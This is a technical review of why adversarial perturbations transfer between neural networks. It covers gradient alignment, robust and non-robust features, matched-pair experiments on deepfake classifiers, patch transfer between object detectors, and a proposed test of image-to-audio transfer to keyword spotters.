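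One choice is how to resize the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 102 pixels for every cell in the 49-by-10 grid of the *Hello Edge* keyword spotter. If resizing averages those pixels, and the perturbation moves each one up or down by ε at random, the typical change in a cell is ε/√102, or about a tenth of ε. A spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and 100 frames has about four pixels per cell, so the typical change would be about half of ε. In either case, averaging would weaken smooth perturbations less than fine-grained ones.

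The map also has to convert brightness into loudness. If white stands for the loudest sound and black for one 80 dB quieter, the usual image limit of ε = 16/255 becomes 5 dB, enough to triple the energy in a cell or cut it to a third. If the scale covers only 40 dB, the limit becomes 2.5 dB. An attacker could therefore double the perturbation allowed in decibels by choosing the wider scale, without changing ε.

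Even with a sensible map, there is little reason to expect an image perturbation to affect an ordinary keyword spotter, which normally starts from random weights and learns only from speech. In the wav2vec experiments, the feature-level attack barely affected models that had all learned from the same speech unless they shared pre-trained weights. An image classifier and a keyword spotter have even less in common, since they learn from different types of data.

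Audio networks that start from ImageNet weights, such as the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, are the exception. They may keep some of the image network's features after training on sound, so a perturbation that disrupts those features might affect both networks. Networks trained only on spectrograms might also learn simple edge detectors similar to an image classifier's, but it is speculative whether they would share the classifier's weaknesses.

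As part of a search for factors that limit transfer, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues flattened pictures of handwritten digits into lists of about 16,000 numbers and trained five copies of their speech system on them. Targeted perturbations transferred between the copies 19% of the time. This doesn't test transfer from an image model to an audio model, because both the source and the target had learned from pictures. Flattening also separated neighbouring pixels, and the MFCC calculation isn't designed for pictures.

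### How to test it

A direct test could use ResNet-50 as the source, with its ordinary ImageNet weights and no training on sound. It would need three keyword spotters as targets, all trained on the same clips from Speech Commands:

1. a ResNet-50 that starts from the source's ImageNet weights
2. a ResNet-50 that starts from random weights
3. a small convolutional spotter, such as DS-CNN, that also starts from random weights.

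The first two models differ only in their starting weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the ImageNet weights. All three should take the same log-mel spectrogram as input, so the experimenter can add the same perturbation to each.

The experimenter should fix the map before seeing any results. It could turn each spectrogram s, measured in decibels, into a grey picture R(s) of the size that the source expects. A feature-level attack on the source would then solve

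maximise ‖F_k(R(s + d)) − F_k(R(s))‖₂, with no cell changed by more than 5 dB

where F_k is the output of a middle layer and d is the perturbation. Computing the gradient through R avoids having to shrink a finished perturbation, and the attack needs no ImageNet label for a picture of a spoken word.

Transfer is most likely in this version, because the experimenter computes the perturbation from the spectrogram it will alter. Testing whether a perturbation made for images transfers to a speech model requires a second version, in which the experimenter computes a universal perturbation from photographs and then maps it onto the spectrogram. If the first version fails, the second is unlikely to work.

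Each altered spectrogram needs two controls, one with random changes of the same size and one with the cells of the perturbation shuffled. The experimenter should count only clips that all three spotters label correctly before the attack, because the model trained from random weights may be less accurate. A direct PGD attack on each spotter would also show whether one is simply easier to fool.

The effect of the ImageNet weights is then

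T = [E₁(d) − E₁(shuffled d)] − [E₂(d) − E₂(shuffled d)]

where E₁ and E₂ are the error rates of the first and second spotters. As an invented example, suppose the first mislabels 30% of clips under the perturbation and 10% under the shuffled version, while the second mislabels 14% and 9%. T is then 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The five-point effect on the second spotter would suggest that some transfer can occur without shared weights. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much these figures vary by chance.

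A positive result would still apply only to spectrograms. To test an attack on sound, the experimenter would have to turn each altered spectrogram back into a recording, including those with the shuffled and random perturbations.

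## Why does a perturbation made for one network affect another?

A perturbation transfers if it moves the input in a direction that also raises the other network's loss. The two networks need to respond similarly to small changes in the same input, but their weights can be different. A short calculation shows that a slight similarity in their responses can be enough.

### A first-order estimate

Let h be the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the input, and g the gradient of the target model's loss. The fast gradient sign method moves each input value by ε in the direction of the sign of hᵢ. If the target's gradient stays about the same over such a short distance, its loss changes by

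ΔL ≈ ε · Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ)

The change to each input value raises the target's loss by ε|gᵢ| where the two gradients have the same sign, and lowers it by the same amount where they don't. In a direct attack on the target, every sign matches, so the loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|.

Now suppose that all n entries of g have the same size m, and that a share p of them agree in sign with h. Then

ΔL ≈ εm · [pn − (1 − p)n] = (2p − 1) · εmn

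A direct attack raises the loss by εmn, and the transferred perturbation raises it by 2p − 1 times as much. Random noise typically changes the loss by about εm√n, so the transferred perturbation typically has about (2p − 1)√n times the effect of noise.

| Share of signs that agree (p) | Effect relative to a direct attack | Relative to noise, 150,528 inputs (image) | Relative to noise, 490 inputs (*Hello Edge* grid) |
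|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | none | none |
| 0.55 | 10% | 39 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.60 | 20% | 78 times | 4.4 times |

Agreement of 55% is barely better than chance for any one pixel, but that small advantage adds up over a whole image. On the keyword spotter's small grid, the same agreement has only about twice the effect of noise, so transfer is harder to tell from noise there.

At p = 0.60, a perturbation needs five times the ε of a direct attack to raise the target's loss by the same amount. DeepFool and other minimal-change attacks don't leave that margin, because they make the perturbation only just large enough to fool the network it was made for.

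If the entries of g differ in size, the effect on the target's loss depends on the share of the gradient's total absolute value that lies where the signs agree. Suppose the signs agree at 60% of the pixels, but those pixels account for only 45% of the total. The transferred perturbation then lowers the target's loss by 10% of what a direct attack would add.

Gu and colleagues describe a measured counterpart of 2p − 1 that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2021. It is the change in the target's output under a transferred perturbation divided by the change under a direct attack.

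The approximation fails in several situations. A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. A very confident network can have a gradient near zero at the original image and a steep one a little further away, so the estimate is too low. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of vision attacks that some researchers also doubt that networks behave linearly under large perturbations. PGD recomputes the source's gradient at every step, so the source and target gradients may agree at the original image but not at later steps.

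*The Scissors Effect* (2026) gives evidence of this last problem from eight pairs of source and target models. It recorded whether adding random resizing to the attack changed the outcome for each of 500 ImageNet images. Sign agreement at the original image did not correlate significantly with these changes in any pair. Agreement averaged over the attack's ten steps correlated with them in all eight, but only weakly (typically 0.22). The link was more reliable over whole sets of images, where average agreement and attack success rate rose or fell together in every pair.

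### Sensitivity, alignment and a stable source

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made the same approximation for perturbations with a limited Euclidean length. The target's loss then changes by

ΔL ≈ ε · S · R, with S = ‖g‖₂ and R = (h · g) / (‖h‖₂ ‖g‖₂)

S is the target's sensitivity, the length of its gradient. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. R corresponds to 2p − 1 and equals 1 in a direct attack.

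They added a third factor, the variability of the source's loss surface. To measure it, they trained copies of the source model on different samples of the same kind of data and computed the variance of the loss at a given input across these copies. If the surface changes a lot from one training set to the next, the attack may find an input where the loss is high only for the copy it was made on.

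Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. For the digits, they trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. They built two versions of each kind of model, one with strong regularisation (a training penalty that keeps the learned function smooth) and one with little or none.

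The strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. Attacks made on strongly regularised source models transferred better, even with only a fifth of the source training data. Gradient alignment between source and target on the unaltered digits also correlated with the ratio of the target's error under transferred attacks to its error under direct attacks.

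S and the variance are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. For instance, a logistic regression model had the largest gradients in the digit experiment but wasn't the most vulnerable. The neural networks in these tests had two fully connected layers and no convolutional ones, so the results may not hold for the backbones of detectors and keyword spotters.

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, a small 2026 study outside vision, found no link between gradient alignment and damage (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). Transferred attacks even affected two models whose gradients were no better aligned with the source model's than random directions. The researchers suspect that the way they fitted a surrogate model created the differences in damage, so the study is weak evidence against the theory.

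Adversarially trained models can be good sources, perhaps because they are stable. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made on these models transferred better than those made on ordinary models, and attributed this to the adversarially trained models' reliance on more general features. *RobustBlack* (2024), however, tested extremely robust models and found that robust sources did worse against non-robust targets. A moderately robust source may therefore help an attacker more than an extremely robust one.

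### Shared patterns in the data

The calculation doesn't explain why separately trained networks would have aligned gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same task learn similar weights. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) points out that later work found ImageNet models don't.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause is in the data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns that people can't see. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as useful if it correlates with the correct label:

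E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker is allowed:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features in this way can fool both.

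To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Put the altered image into a new training set with the label "cat", and repeat for the other images.
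4. Train a new classifier on this set and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
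| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more convincing, because a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call dogs cats and would have failed on real dogs. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations. With random labels, some of the accuracy may come from traces of visible features in the perturbations.

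A different classifier trained on the perturbed images learned patterns that hold in ordinary photographs, so the perturbations can't consist only of quirks of the classifier they were computed on. To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images perturbed using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the theory, but five designs are a small sample, and a later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, disputes how generally useful these patterns are.

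Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also tested images designed not to transfer. When the researchers applied the random alterations used in the model's training to these images, the attacked model gave the correct label again about 86% of the time. So perturbations that exploit one model's quirks seem fragile as well as hard to transfer. The researchers expect most adversarial examples to fall between the two kinds.

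*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another explanation, based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. An attacker can push many features a little, so that their small side effects add up to a large change in one.

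In a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally increased vulnerability to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks also showed signs of less superposition, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to change it directly in a real network. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they interpret the experiment on mislabelled images as evidence that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful circuits. None of their main experiments measured transfer, and their theory could explain it only if features overlapped in similar ways in separately trained networks.

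### Overlapping directions

A network usually has many adversarial directions, so another network doesn't have to share all of them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could fool a network on the same image. They proved that the largest number of perpendicular directions that each keep at least a share α of the full gradient's effect is

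k = 1/α², rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs

If a perturbation needs only 20% of the gradient's full effect to succeed, there is room for 25 perpendicular ones.

On handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 such perturbations per image for one fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second one. With two convolutional networks, about 15 perturbations fooled the first, and only 2 of those also fooled the second. Even so, random mixtures of the 15 fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

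Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before its label changes. In the adversarial direction, this distance averaged 1.64 for one source network. The target's distance differed from it by only 0.32, or by 0.63 if the target was adversarially trained. The perturbations had a length of 5, which was enough to cross both networks' decision boundaries.

Adversarial examples don't always transfer, even between two accurate models that are both vulnerable to them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in each image so that the product of their values was negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. Only the quadratic model could use this product. Both models remained vulnerable, but their perturbations no longer transferred because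 the models now relied on different patterns.

### What preprocessing does to alignment

So far, the perturbation has reached both networks unchanged. A detector may resize or crop the image first, and a keyword spotter has its front end. To first order, such processing turns a perturbation δ into Jδ, where J contains the derivative of each processed value with respect to each original one. The target's loss then changes by

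ΔL ≈ g_z · Jδ

where g_z is the gradient at the backbone's own input. A direct attack includes J in its calculation, but a perturbation made on another model may not.

Suppose a classifier and a detector have identical backbones, but the detector first halves the width and height of the image by averaging blocks of four pixels. If the classifier's gradient alternates in sign within a block, the attack changes the four pixels by +ε, −ε, −ε and +ε. These changes average to zero, so this part of the perturbation never reaches the detector's backbone. All four pixels have the same influence on the detector's loss, so the perturbation matches the sign of the detector's gradient on only two of them, and p in the first-order estimate falls from 1 to 0.5. Averaging would leave a perturbation that moved all four pixels by +ε unchanged.

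Cropping can have a similar effect. Many networks pool or skip pixels on a fixed grid, and removing one row of pixels shifts the image relative to that grid. A fine pattern that matched the network's gradient before the shift may oppose it afterwards. This could explain why removing one row weakened the "tennis ball" attack described earlier.

The effect of resizing therefore depends on which part of a perturbation is fine-grained. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a source model's gradient combines a part shared with other models and a part specific to the source, and that the specific part is mostly fine detail. If so, shrinking an image mainly removes detail that wouldn't have transferred anyway. A perturbation made up mostly of such detail would lose nearly all its effect, while a smoother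 one could survive.

Attacks that randomly transform the image as they run, such as TI-DIM, tend to produce perturbations that work under many versions of J. Such transformations don't always help. *The Scissors Effect* found that random resizing moved an ordinary source model's gradient towards directions that transfer, but moved a robust source model's gradient away from them.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studies purifiers, which try to clean an image before a model processes it. Perturbations computed through a diffusion-based purifier transferred best, with an average success rate of 80.4%. Those computed through a weak purifier may depend on regions that a stronger one removes.

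The front end of a keyword spotter discards much more information than resizing an image does. For the *Hello Edge* front end, J has 490 rows and 16,000 columns, so at least 15,510 perpendicular directions of change in the sound wave have no first-order effect on the network's input. On average, a small random change has only about 3% of its energy in the remaining directions. A perturbation made on a raw-waveform model is not constrained to avoid the directions that the front end discards.

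Sharing a front end doesn't make transfer between two spotters easy, even though both discard the same directions, which should help. In the spoken-digit experiment described earlier, transfer rose when trainable layers replaced the MFCCs. The front end's logarithm may be part of the reason, because it makes J change quickly as sound is added to quiet frequency bands, and the first-order estimate soon becomes inaccurate.

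### Changing the head

When two models share a backbone but not a head, a perturbation that changes the backbone's features by ΔF changes the target's loss by about

ΔL ≈ g_F · ΔF

where g_F is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to those features. An attack on the source's final output looks for a ΔF that matters to the source's head. Suppose a classifier's head depends only on feature 1 and a detector's head only on feature 2. An attack on the classifier's label might change the features by (4, 0), which has no effect on the detector. A feature-level attack doesn't depend on the head and might change them by (3, 3), which affects both.

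Even a large ΔF does little harm if it is nearly perpendicular to g_F, so feature-level attacks make transfer to a new head more likely but can't guarantee it.

If the backbones also differ, the argument needs a further assumption. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which concerns models that control robots, assumes that a matrix A turns the source's features into the target's, apart from an error that changes by at most ε_E under attack. It follows that

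‖ΔF_target‖ ≥ σ · ‖ΔF_source‖ − ε_E

where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction. With σ = 0.5, a source change of 10 and an error of 2, the target's features must change by at least 3. If the target lacks even one of the source's features, σ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

This assumption seems more reasonable for layers near the input. Klause and Bunzel compared many convolutional image classifiers and found that their early layers were the most similar.

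In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), universal perturbations of the pixels transferred between classifiers, but changes added directly to one classifier's internal features mostly didn't work in another, except occasionally at the first layer. The classifiers all take the same pixels as input, but a feature in the same position can represent something different in each. A feature-level attack avoids this problem because it changes the pixels, from which each network computes its own features.

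### A different kind of input

This argument doesn't extend from an image classifier to an ordinary keyword spotter. It compares how two networks respond to the same input, and a photograph and a recording have no pixels or samples in common. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate sets of input values, so a perturbation made specifically for one has no effect on the other.

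Mapping the image perturbation onto a spectrogram lets both networks take it as input, but they were still trained on different data. There is no reason to expect a faint texture that helps a classifier recognise dogs to help a spotter recognise "yes", so the expected sign agreement is 50%. With 490 inputs of equal influence, such a perturbation would still typically change the spotter's loss by about 4.5% as much as a direct attack, but would be as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Audio networks that start from ImageNet weights may be an exception.

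## How well does architectural similarity predict transfer?

Architectural similarity partly predicts transfer. In a large experiment that varied architecture separately from training, giving two classifiers the same backbone raised the transfer rate by 13 or 22 percentage points, depending on the attack. Under one of the two attacks, training data mattered more than architecture. Perturbations can also transfer well from one network to another but badly in the opposite direction, which no single similarity score can predict.

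In most of the experiments described earlier, design, starting weights and training data varied together. Separating their effects requires many networks in which each factor varies independently.

### Sixty classifiers in matched pairs

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained such a set. Their models decide whether a picture of a face is real or a deepfake, meaning that someone has generated or altered it with AI. Researchers call these systems detectors, but they give one label to the whole image and draw no boxes, so they are image classifiers in the sense used here. The set contains one classifier for every combination of:

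- six backbones, of which three are convolutional (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T)
- two kinds of pre-training, on ImageNet photographs or on face recognition
- five training sets, of which four contain one type of deepfake each and the fifth combines all four.

Mamede and colleagues compared 60 classifiers, which form 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs of a source and a different target. They used each classifier to perturb 2,000 deepfakes with two attacks, both with an ε of 8/255. An attack succeeded if the target classified as real an image that it had previously recognised as fake. The first attack was a version of AutoAttack. The second, CW-EOT, resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack but averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, so the perturbation depends less on exact alignment. When the source was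 also the target, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on average.

Simply comparing all pairs that share a backbone with all pairs that don't would be slightly unfair. Two different classifiers with the same backbone must differ in pre-training or training data, while two with different backbones may match in both. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that were alike in everything else. For example, they took all pairs in which the source had ImageNet pre-training and learned from swapped faces, while the target had face-recognition pre-training and learned from edited faces. There are 36 such pairs, 6 with the same backbone and 30 with different ones. For each group h of this kind, they computed

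d_h = (mean success rate, same backbone) − (mean success rate, different backbones)

and then averaged d_h over all the groups. Source and target can each have ten combinations of pre-training and training data, which gives 100 groups. In ten of these, the two have identical settings, so a pair with the same backbone would be one classifier attacking itself. That leaves 90 groups. The other characteristics had comparisons of the same kind, and the table shows how many percentage points each one added to the success rate.

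| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pre-training | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training set | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Leaving out any one backbone or training set didn't change which effects were largest. The bottom row is the most relevant to detectors and keyword spotters, because often all they share with a given classifier is being convolutional. Even among classifiers doing the same task, sharing only that added just a few points.

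The top row doesn't isolate the effect of design. In 40 of the 90 groups, source and target had the same kind of pre-training, so classifiers with the same backbone also started from the same trained weights. In the other 50, they shared only the design. The published average combines the two cases, but Mamede and colleagues have released the result for every pair, so other researchers could average each case separately.

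Shared weights can't explain all of the pre-training effect. That comparison has 870 groups, and in 750 of them the source and target have different backbones and therefore different weights. Suppose that sharing pre-training added the maximum of 100 points in each of the remaining 120 groups. To produce the overall average of 21.25 under CW-EOT, the 750 groups would still need an average effect of

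(870 × 21.25 − 120 × 100) / 750 = 8.65 points

Networks of different designs therefore became more vulnerable to each other's perturbations after pre-training on the same kind of data. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features. For AutoAttack, the effect is too small for this calculation to rule anything out.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that classifiers with the same backbone are sensitive to similar small changes, that classifiers with the same data learn overlapping features, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees. They didn't measure gradients or features, so this explanation is a hypothesis. They also trained each of the 60 combinations only once, so the results don't show how much transfer varies between training runs.

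### Average transfer and the best source

Averaged over every possible source, perturbations fooled the target 7.21% of the time under AutoAttack and 19.52% under CW-EOT. A company that tested its classifier with perturbations from only one other model could underestimate the risk, because different sources can fool a target on different images. If each of ten hypothetical sources fooled the target on a different tenth of the images, the average success rate would be 10%, but every image would have a source that worked.

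Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation from any eligible source classifier fooled the target. With all 59 other classifiers as sources and both attacks, 96.37% of images were vulnerable. After they excluded every source that had the target's backbone and every source whose training set contained all of the target's deepfakes, 64.48% were still vulnerable. The CW-EOT attack alone accounted for 62.59%.

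This 64.48% is an upper limit because it assumes that an attacker can pick the best perturbation for each image after seeing which ones worked. The exclusions left 30 or 40 sources for each target, so with two attacks every image had 60 or 80 chances to fool the target. Some images may have been close enough to the target's threshold for random noise to move them across it, and the researchers report no noise control. The eligible sources could also share the target's pre-training, which had the largest effect under CW-EOT. A classifier with an unusual backbone can still be vulnerable, but the researchers didn't test transfer between models that have nothing in common. Robustness tests should use several varied sources and report the worst result as well as the average.

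### Similar architectures, different training

If design determined transfer, two networks with the same design should fool each other however they had been trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared four ways of training a network on small photographs. One was ordinary supervised training with labels. The other three were self-supervised, so they needed no labels:

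- contrastive learning, which teaches the network to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar features
- masked image modelling, as in the MAE transformers described earlier
- diffusion, in which it learns to remove noise.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each self-supervised network's features and attacked all the classifiers using the same cross-entropy loss. They report that perturbations transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception-v3) but poorly between a supervised ResNet and a contrastive one. They conclude that training method affects transfer much more than architecture does.

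This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training method. Li and colleagues describe both ResNets as ResNet-50s, but their list of training settings gives the contrastive network as a ResNet-18. The supervised network was also trained for only 50 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for the contrastive one. The masked-image and diffusion models had different architectures from the ResNets, so the poor transfer to them could be due to either architecture or training. Still, perturbations transferred well between a ResNet-50 and an Inception-v3, which are less similar in design than a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

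Li and colleagues explain the result by questioning how useful non-robust features are. They used a procedure from Ilyas and colleagues to make two versions of the Tiny-ImageNet photographs, one with only the non-robust features of a supervised network and one with only robust features. They trained new networks on each version. The table shows each network's accuracy as a percentage of what the same training method achieved with ordinary photographs.

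| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0 | 64.5 |
| Contrastive | 77.5 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion | 86.1 | 14.1 |

Only the supervised network could make much use of the non-robust features, which Li and colleagues call shortcuts specific to one training method. If they are right, a perturbation that exploits these shortcuts will fool other supervised networks but have little effect on a network that never learned them. The result limits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, since a new network trained the same way could still use the features.

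The attacker's choice of loss can also make two training methods look further apart than they are. In another test by Li and colleagues, a classifier labelled 78.51% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.31% when the attack raised the contrastive loss, to 33.20% when the attack pushed the features away from their original values, and to 0.78% when the attack targeted the cross-entropy loss. An attacker who raised only the contrastive loss would have greatly underestimated the classifier's vulnerability.

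### Adversarially trained sources

*Defense That Attacks* also varied training, comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. It adversarially trained 36 architectures with an ε of only 2/255, which made them moderately robust. It then measured transfer from four small networks to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and carries over part of the result from earlier steps. The attack used an ε of 16/255 and ran on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the targets' average accuracy in percent.

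| Source of perturbation | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary networks | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Attacks made on adversarially trained models did more damage than attacks from ordinary models, to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. The difference was larger for adversarially trained targets, which lost about 16 points to attacks from ordinary models and 51 to attacks from adversarially trained ones.

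The results for individual pairs show how training changes the importance of architecture. The sources included DenseNet-121 and ViT-Tiny, and the targets included larger networks from the same families, DenseNet-201 and ViT-Base. The next table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the two pairs within a family and the two pairs across families. Each source and each target counts once in each average, as in the earlier calculation for models trained on driving scenes.

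| Training of source → target | Same family | Different family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 58.1 | 35.7 | 22.5 |
| Adversarial → adversarial | 59.3 | 42.9 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial → ordinary | 53.6 | 49.8 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary → adversarial | 18.7 | 14.5 | 4.2 |

Belonging to the same architecture family made a large difference to transfer when both networks had the same kind of training and a small one when they didn't. These results cover only four designs and one attack, but they suggest that the effect of a shared architecture depends on how the networks were trained.

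Adversarially trained models were generally better sources, but when the target was a larger version of the source and was ordinary (not adversarially trained), an ordinary source lowered the target's accuracy more. For example, perturbations from the ordinary DenseNet-121 lowered the accuracy of the ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, while those from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 lowered it to 11.95%. The same was true from EfficientNet-B0 to B7 and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. The advantage of adversarially trained sources against ordinary targets therefore came mainly from pairs with less similar designs.

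*Defense That Attacks* offers the explanation that adversarially trained models rely on more general features, and supports it with maps of the pixels that most influenced the classifier. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and the background. These maps are only examples, and the paper doesn't measure whether such maps predict transfer.

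### Measuring similarity by features

Instead of comparing designs, a researcher can measure how similarly two networks respond to the same images. Klause and Bunzel did this for 20 convolutional classifiers, from AlexNet to large RegNets, with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). It works in three steps:

1. Run the same set of images through both networks.
2. For one layer in each network, record how similar the features are for every pair of images.
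3. Compare the two sets of similarities, which gives a score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same pattern).

Averaging the similarity over all pairs of layers gives a score for the two networks. These scores ranged only from 0.32 (VGG-11 and DenseNet-201) to 0.57 (SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks for mobile devices). The average includes comparisons between layers with different functions, such as the first layer of one network and the last layer of the other. Klause and Bunzel therefore designed a second score that compares only layers at about the same relative depth. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and was high for pairs within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families.

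Neither similarity score predicted transfer consistently. Several kinds of correlation suggested a relationship when the source model was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet, but not when it was a ResNet or RegNet. No attack showed a consistent correlation across all source models. SqueezeNet and MNASNet had the most similar features of any pair, yet their transfer rate was among the lowest.

Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to predict the transfer rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For untargeted black-box attacks, 73.68% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate. For all untargeted attacks together, only 3.57% were that close, and the tree did worse than always guessing the average rate.

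The good result may have little to do with similarity. Transfer rates for the black-box attacks varied by only about three points between networks, so there was little to predict. The tree could also have learned a typical rate for each network without using the similarity score, because the number of layers identifies many of the networks and the same 20 networks appeared in both the training and the test pairs. A fairer test would leave some networks out of all the training pairs.

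The transfer rates are hard to interpret. Direct attacks reportedly succeeded about 87% of the time, yet transferred Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations succeeded 92% to 93% of the time. Untargeted PGD, which usually transfers better than these minimal-change attacks, had the lowest rate, at 46%. The figures would make more sense if they were the accuracy that the targets kept. If so, correcting them wouldn't change the strength of the correlations, because Klause and Bunzel considered only their size, but it would reverse their conclusion that small networks such as AlexNet are the best sources and large ones the easiest targets.

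### Patches between families of detectors

*AdvSerial* compares transfer across families of object detectors. It trained patches to stop one detector from finding pedestrians, then tested each patch on the others. The five detectors, all trained on COCO photographs, were three YOLO versions, a Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a later version of the transformer detector DETR.

| Patch trained on → tested on | Success rate |
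|---|---|
| YOLOv5 → YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO versions → Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| YOLO versions → Deformable DETR | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| Deformable DETR → YOLO versions | 74.10% to 74.67% |

Patches transferred best within the YOLO family and worst from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, at a rate of 3.81%. That rate probably means no transfer, because in a separate test, plain white, grey and random patches made Faster R-CNN miss between 5.5% and 6.3% of pedestrians at the usual overlap threshold.

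*AdvSerial* attributes the weak transfer to differences in detection heads and training objectives. But the YOLO versions also have a different backbone from Faster R-CNN, which uses a ResNet-50, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Deformable DETR also uses a ResNet-50, yet its patches fooled the YOLO versions about three quarters of the time, so having a different backbone and head evidently doesn't always prevent transfer.

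The figures for Faster R-CNN are also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a patch trained on YOLOv2 fooled Faster R-CNN between 76.62% and 79.24% of the time, far above the 29.90% maximum in the table. Both sets of percentages are consistent with a test on 525 images, so a different number of images probably doesn't explain the gap. Unless the patches differed between the two tests, at least one of the results must be wrong.

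A shared family name is not a reliable sign of similarity either. The patch trained on YOLOv2 reduced the share of pedestrians detected to 63.81% on YOLOv8 and 67.05% on YOLOv10, but only to 92.38% on YOLOv12, whose backbone is based on attention (the main operation in transformers). Most patches from earlier research left YOLOv12's share between about 94% and 98%, so the new patch was only slightly more effective against it.

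### Why a similarity score can't be enough

The results for Deformable DETR reveal a limit on any prediction from similarity. CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, and "has the same backbone" is likewise true in both directions or neither. Let s(A, B) be any such symmetric score, and suppose that the transfer rate T depended only on it, through some function f. Then

T(A → B) = f(s(A, B)) = f(s(B, A)) = T(B → A)

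so transfer would have to be equally strong in both directions. Patches from Deformable DETR fooled the YOLO versions at least 74.10% of the time, while those from the YOLO versions fooled Deformable DETR at most 61.90% of the time. A prediction halfway between these two rates would be wrong by 6.1 points each way, and any other single prediction would be further off in one direction. For the YOLO version whose patch succeeded only 16.19% of the time, the error would be about 29 points.

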